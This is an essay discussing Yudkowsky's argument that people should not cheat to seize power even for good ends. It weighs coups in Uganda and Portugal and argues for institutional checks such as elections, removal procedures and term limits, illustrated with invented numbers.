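Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty for its own sake, but he makes an exception for people who want to take power for everyone's benefit. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that evolution may have favored people who sincerely believed that their rulers were corrupt and that they would rule better, but who used power to benefit themselves once they had it. They wouldn't have needed to plan this, because the belief would have helped them win power and other tendencies would then have led them to use it for themselves.

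If people today have inherited this pattern, taking power will tend to seem right to them whether or not it is. Yudkowsky compares this to running on corrupted hardware. A person can't settle the question by checking again whether their reasons feel benevolent, because they would be using the same hardware to check. He therefore proposes the rule "For the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power", and applies it even when cheating really would help the tribe. He makes the rule this strict because people would otherwise say that the benefit was real in their own case.

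Yudkowsky still thinks actions are right or wrong because of their consequences. He defends the rule because unreliable people will do less harm by following it than by judging each case themselves. People who greatly overestimated the harm they did to others by helping themselves would need the opposite rule, because they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also thinks a well-designed artificial intelligence wouldn't need the rule, because it would lack the human tendency to be corrupted by power.

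The essay offers little evidence for its evolutionary story, but the case for suspicion doesn't depend on that story. Benevolent reasons and a belief in one's own fitness are both weak evidence that someone is fit to rule, because people who would rule badly often have them too.

Two military coups show how little stated reasons reveal. When Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, he said he was a soldier, not a politician, and promised elections. He ruled for eight years, and his regime killed at least tens of thousands of people. In April 1974, Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than 40 years and also promised elections. They held them exactly a year later, and Portugal became a democracy.

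Yudkowsky's rule seems to forbid both coups, so Portugal would have lost a great deal if the officers had followed it. A defender of the rule could reply that the officers weren't cheating, because the dictatorship had left no fair way to remove it. But Amin could have made a similar excuse, since the president he overthrew had banned the opposition. It would have been more useful to ask what Amin and the officers had each agreed to do by a particular date. The Portuguese officers' programme promised elections within 12 months, so everyone would have known if they had broken their word.

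Refusing power can also do harm. If a ship's captain collapses in a storm and the first mate refuses to take command because she suspects she would enjoy it too much, the ship could sink. Plato similarly wrote that the worst penalty for good people who refuse to rule is to be ruled by someone worse. Even an 11 percent chance of ruling well may be a reason to accept an office if the only other candidate has a 5 percent chance.

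But the would-be ruler may also be the one who decides that the other candidate is worse, and that judgement deserves as much suspicion as their opinion of themselves. The first mate doesn't have to make that judgement, because the ship's rules named her next in command before the storm. The captain can also take over again when he recovers. Yudkowsky's warning applies most strongly to people who would have to break fair rules to get power, or who would be hard to remove afterwards. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an office that others have offered and can take back.

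### Checks that don't depend on the ruler's opinion

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Plato was wrong to start by asking who should rule. He proposed asking instead how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. Bendahan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their experiments and recommend that organisations limit leaders' freedom of choice. They accept that controls cost money and slow decisions down, but think corruption may cost more.

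Elections, term limits and procedures for removing a ruler all work without the ruler's agreement that they have governed badly. They differ in how much they depend on other people's judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler could otherwise stay in office for 20 years:

- At an election every four years, voters keep a good ruler 70 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time.
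- A parliament or court can remove a ruler at the end of any year. It removes a bad ruler with a chance of 20 percent and a good one, by mistake, with a chance of 2 percent.
- A term limit ends every ruler's time in office after eight years.

The table shows how long each kind of ruler would stay in power on average if a country used only one of these checks. The last column is for a bad ruler who controls the news well enough to look like a good one.

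| Check | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Bad ruler who looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Elections | 11.1 years | 5.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Removal from office | 16.6 years | 4.9 years | 16.6 years |
| Term limit | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |

Elections and removal work best when the people judging the ruler can tell good government from bad. If the ruler deceives them, both checks protect bad rulers as well as good ones. Of the three checks, only a term limit works equally well against a ruler who has fooled everybody, including themselves. But it also removes good rulers early, and a ruler in their last term no longer has to worry about re-election.

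The checks can make up for one another's weaknesses. Voters don't need to understand economics to notice that they have become poorer, but they may have to wait years to vote, and they can wrongly blame a ruler for a bad harvest. A parliament or court can act within days, but its members may protect a ruler who belongs to their party or attack one who doesn't. A term limit applies whatever anyone thinks of the ruler, but a powerful ruler may be able to abolish it. China's parliament removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, while Xi Jinping was in his first term.

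Under checks such as elections and courts, voters or judges may mistakenly remove a ruler who really is wise and good. But the ruler can also learn from these checks about errors that advisers have hidden and that the ruler could not have found by examining their own motives. A would-be ruler who asks to be exempt is asking everyone else to trust a self-assessment, which the checks exist to replace.

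South Korea used such checks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Parliament voted within hours to end martial law and impeached him eleven days later. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The court could remove him for breaking the constitution whether or not he sincerely believed he was saving the country.
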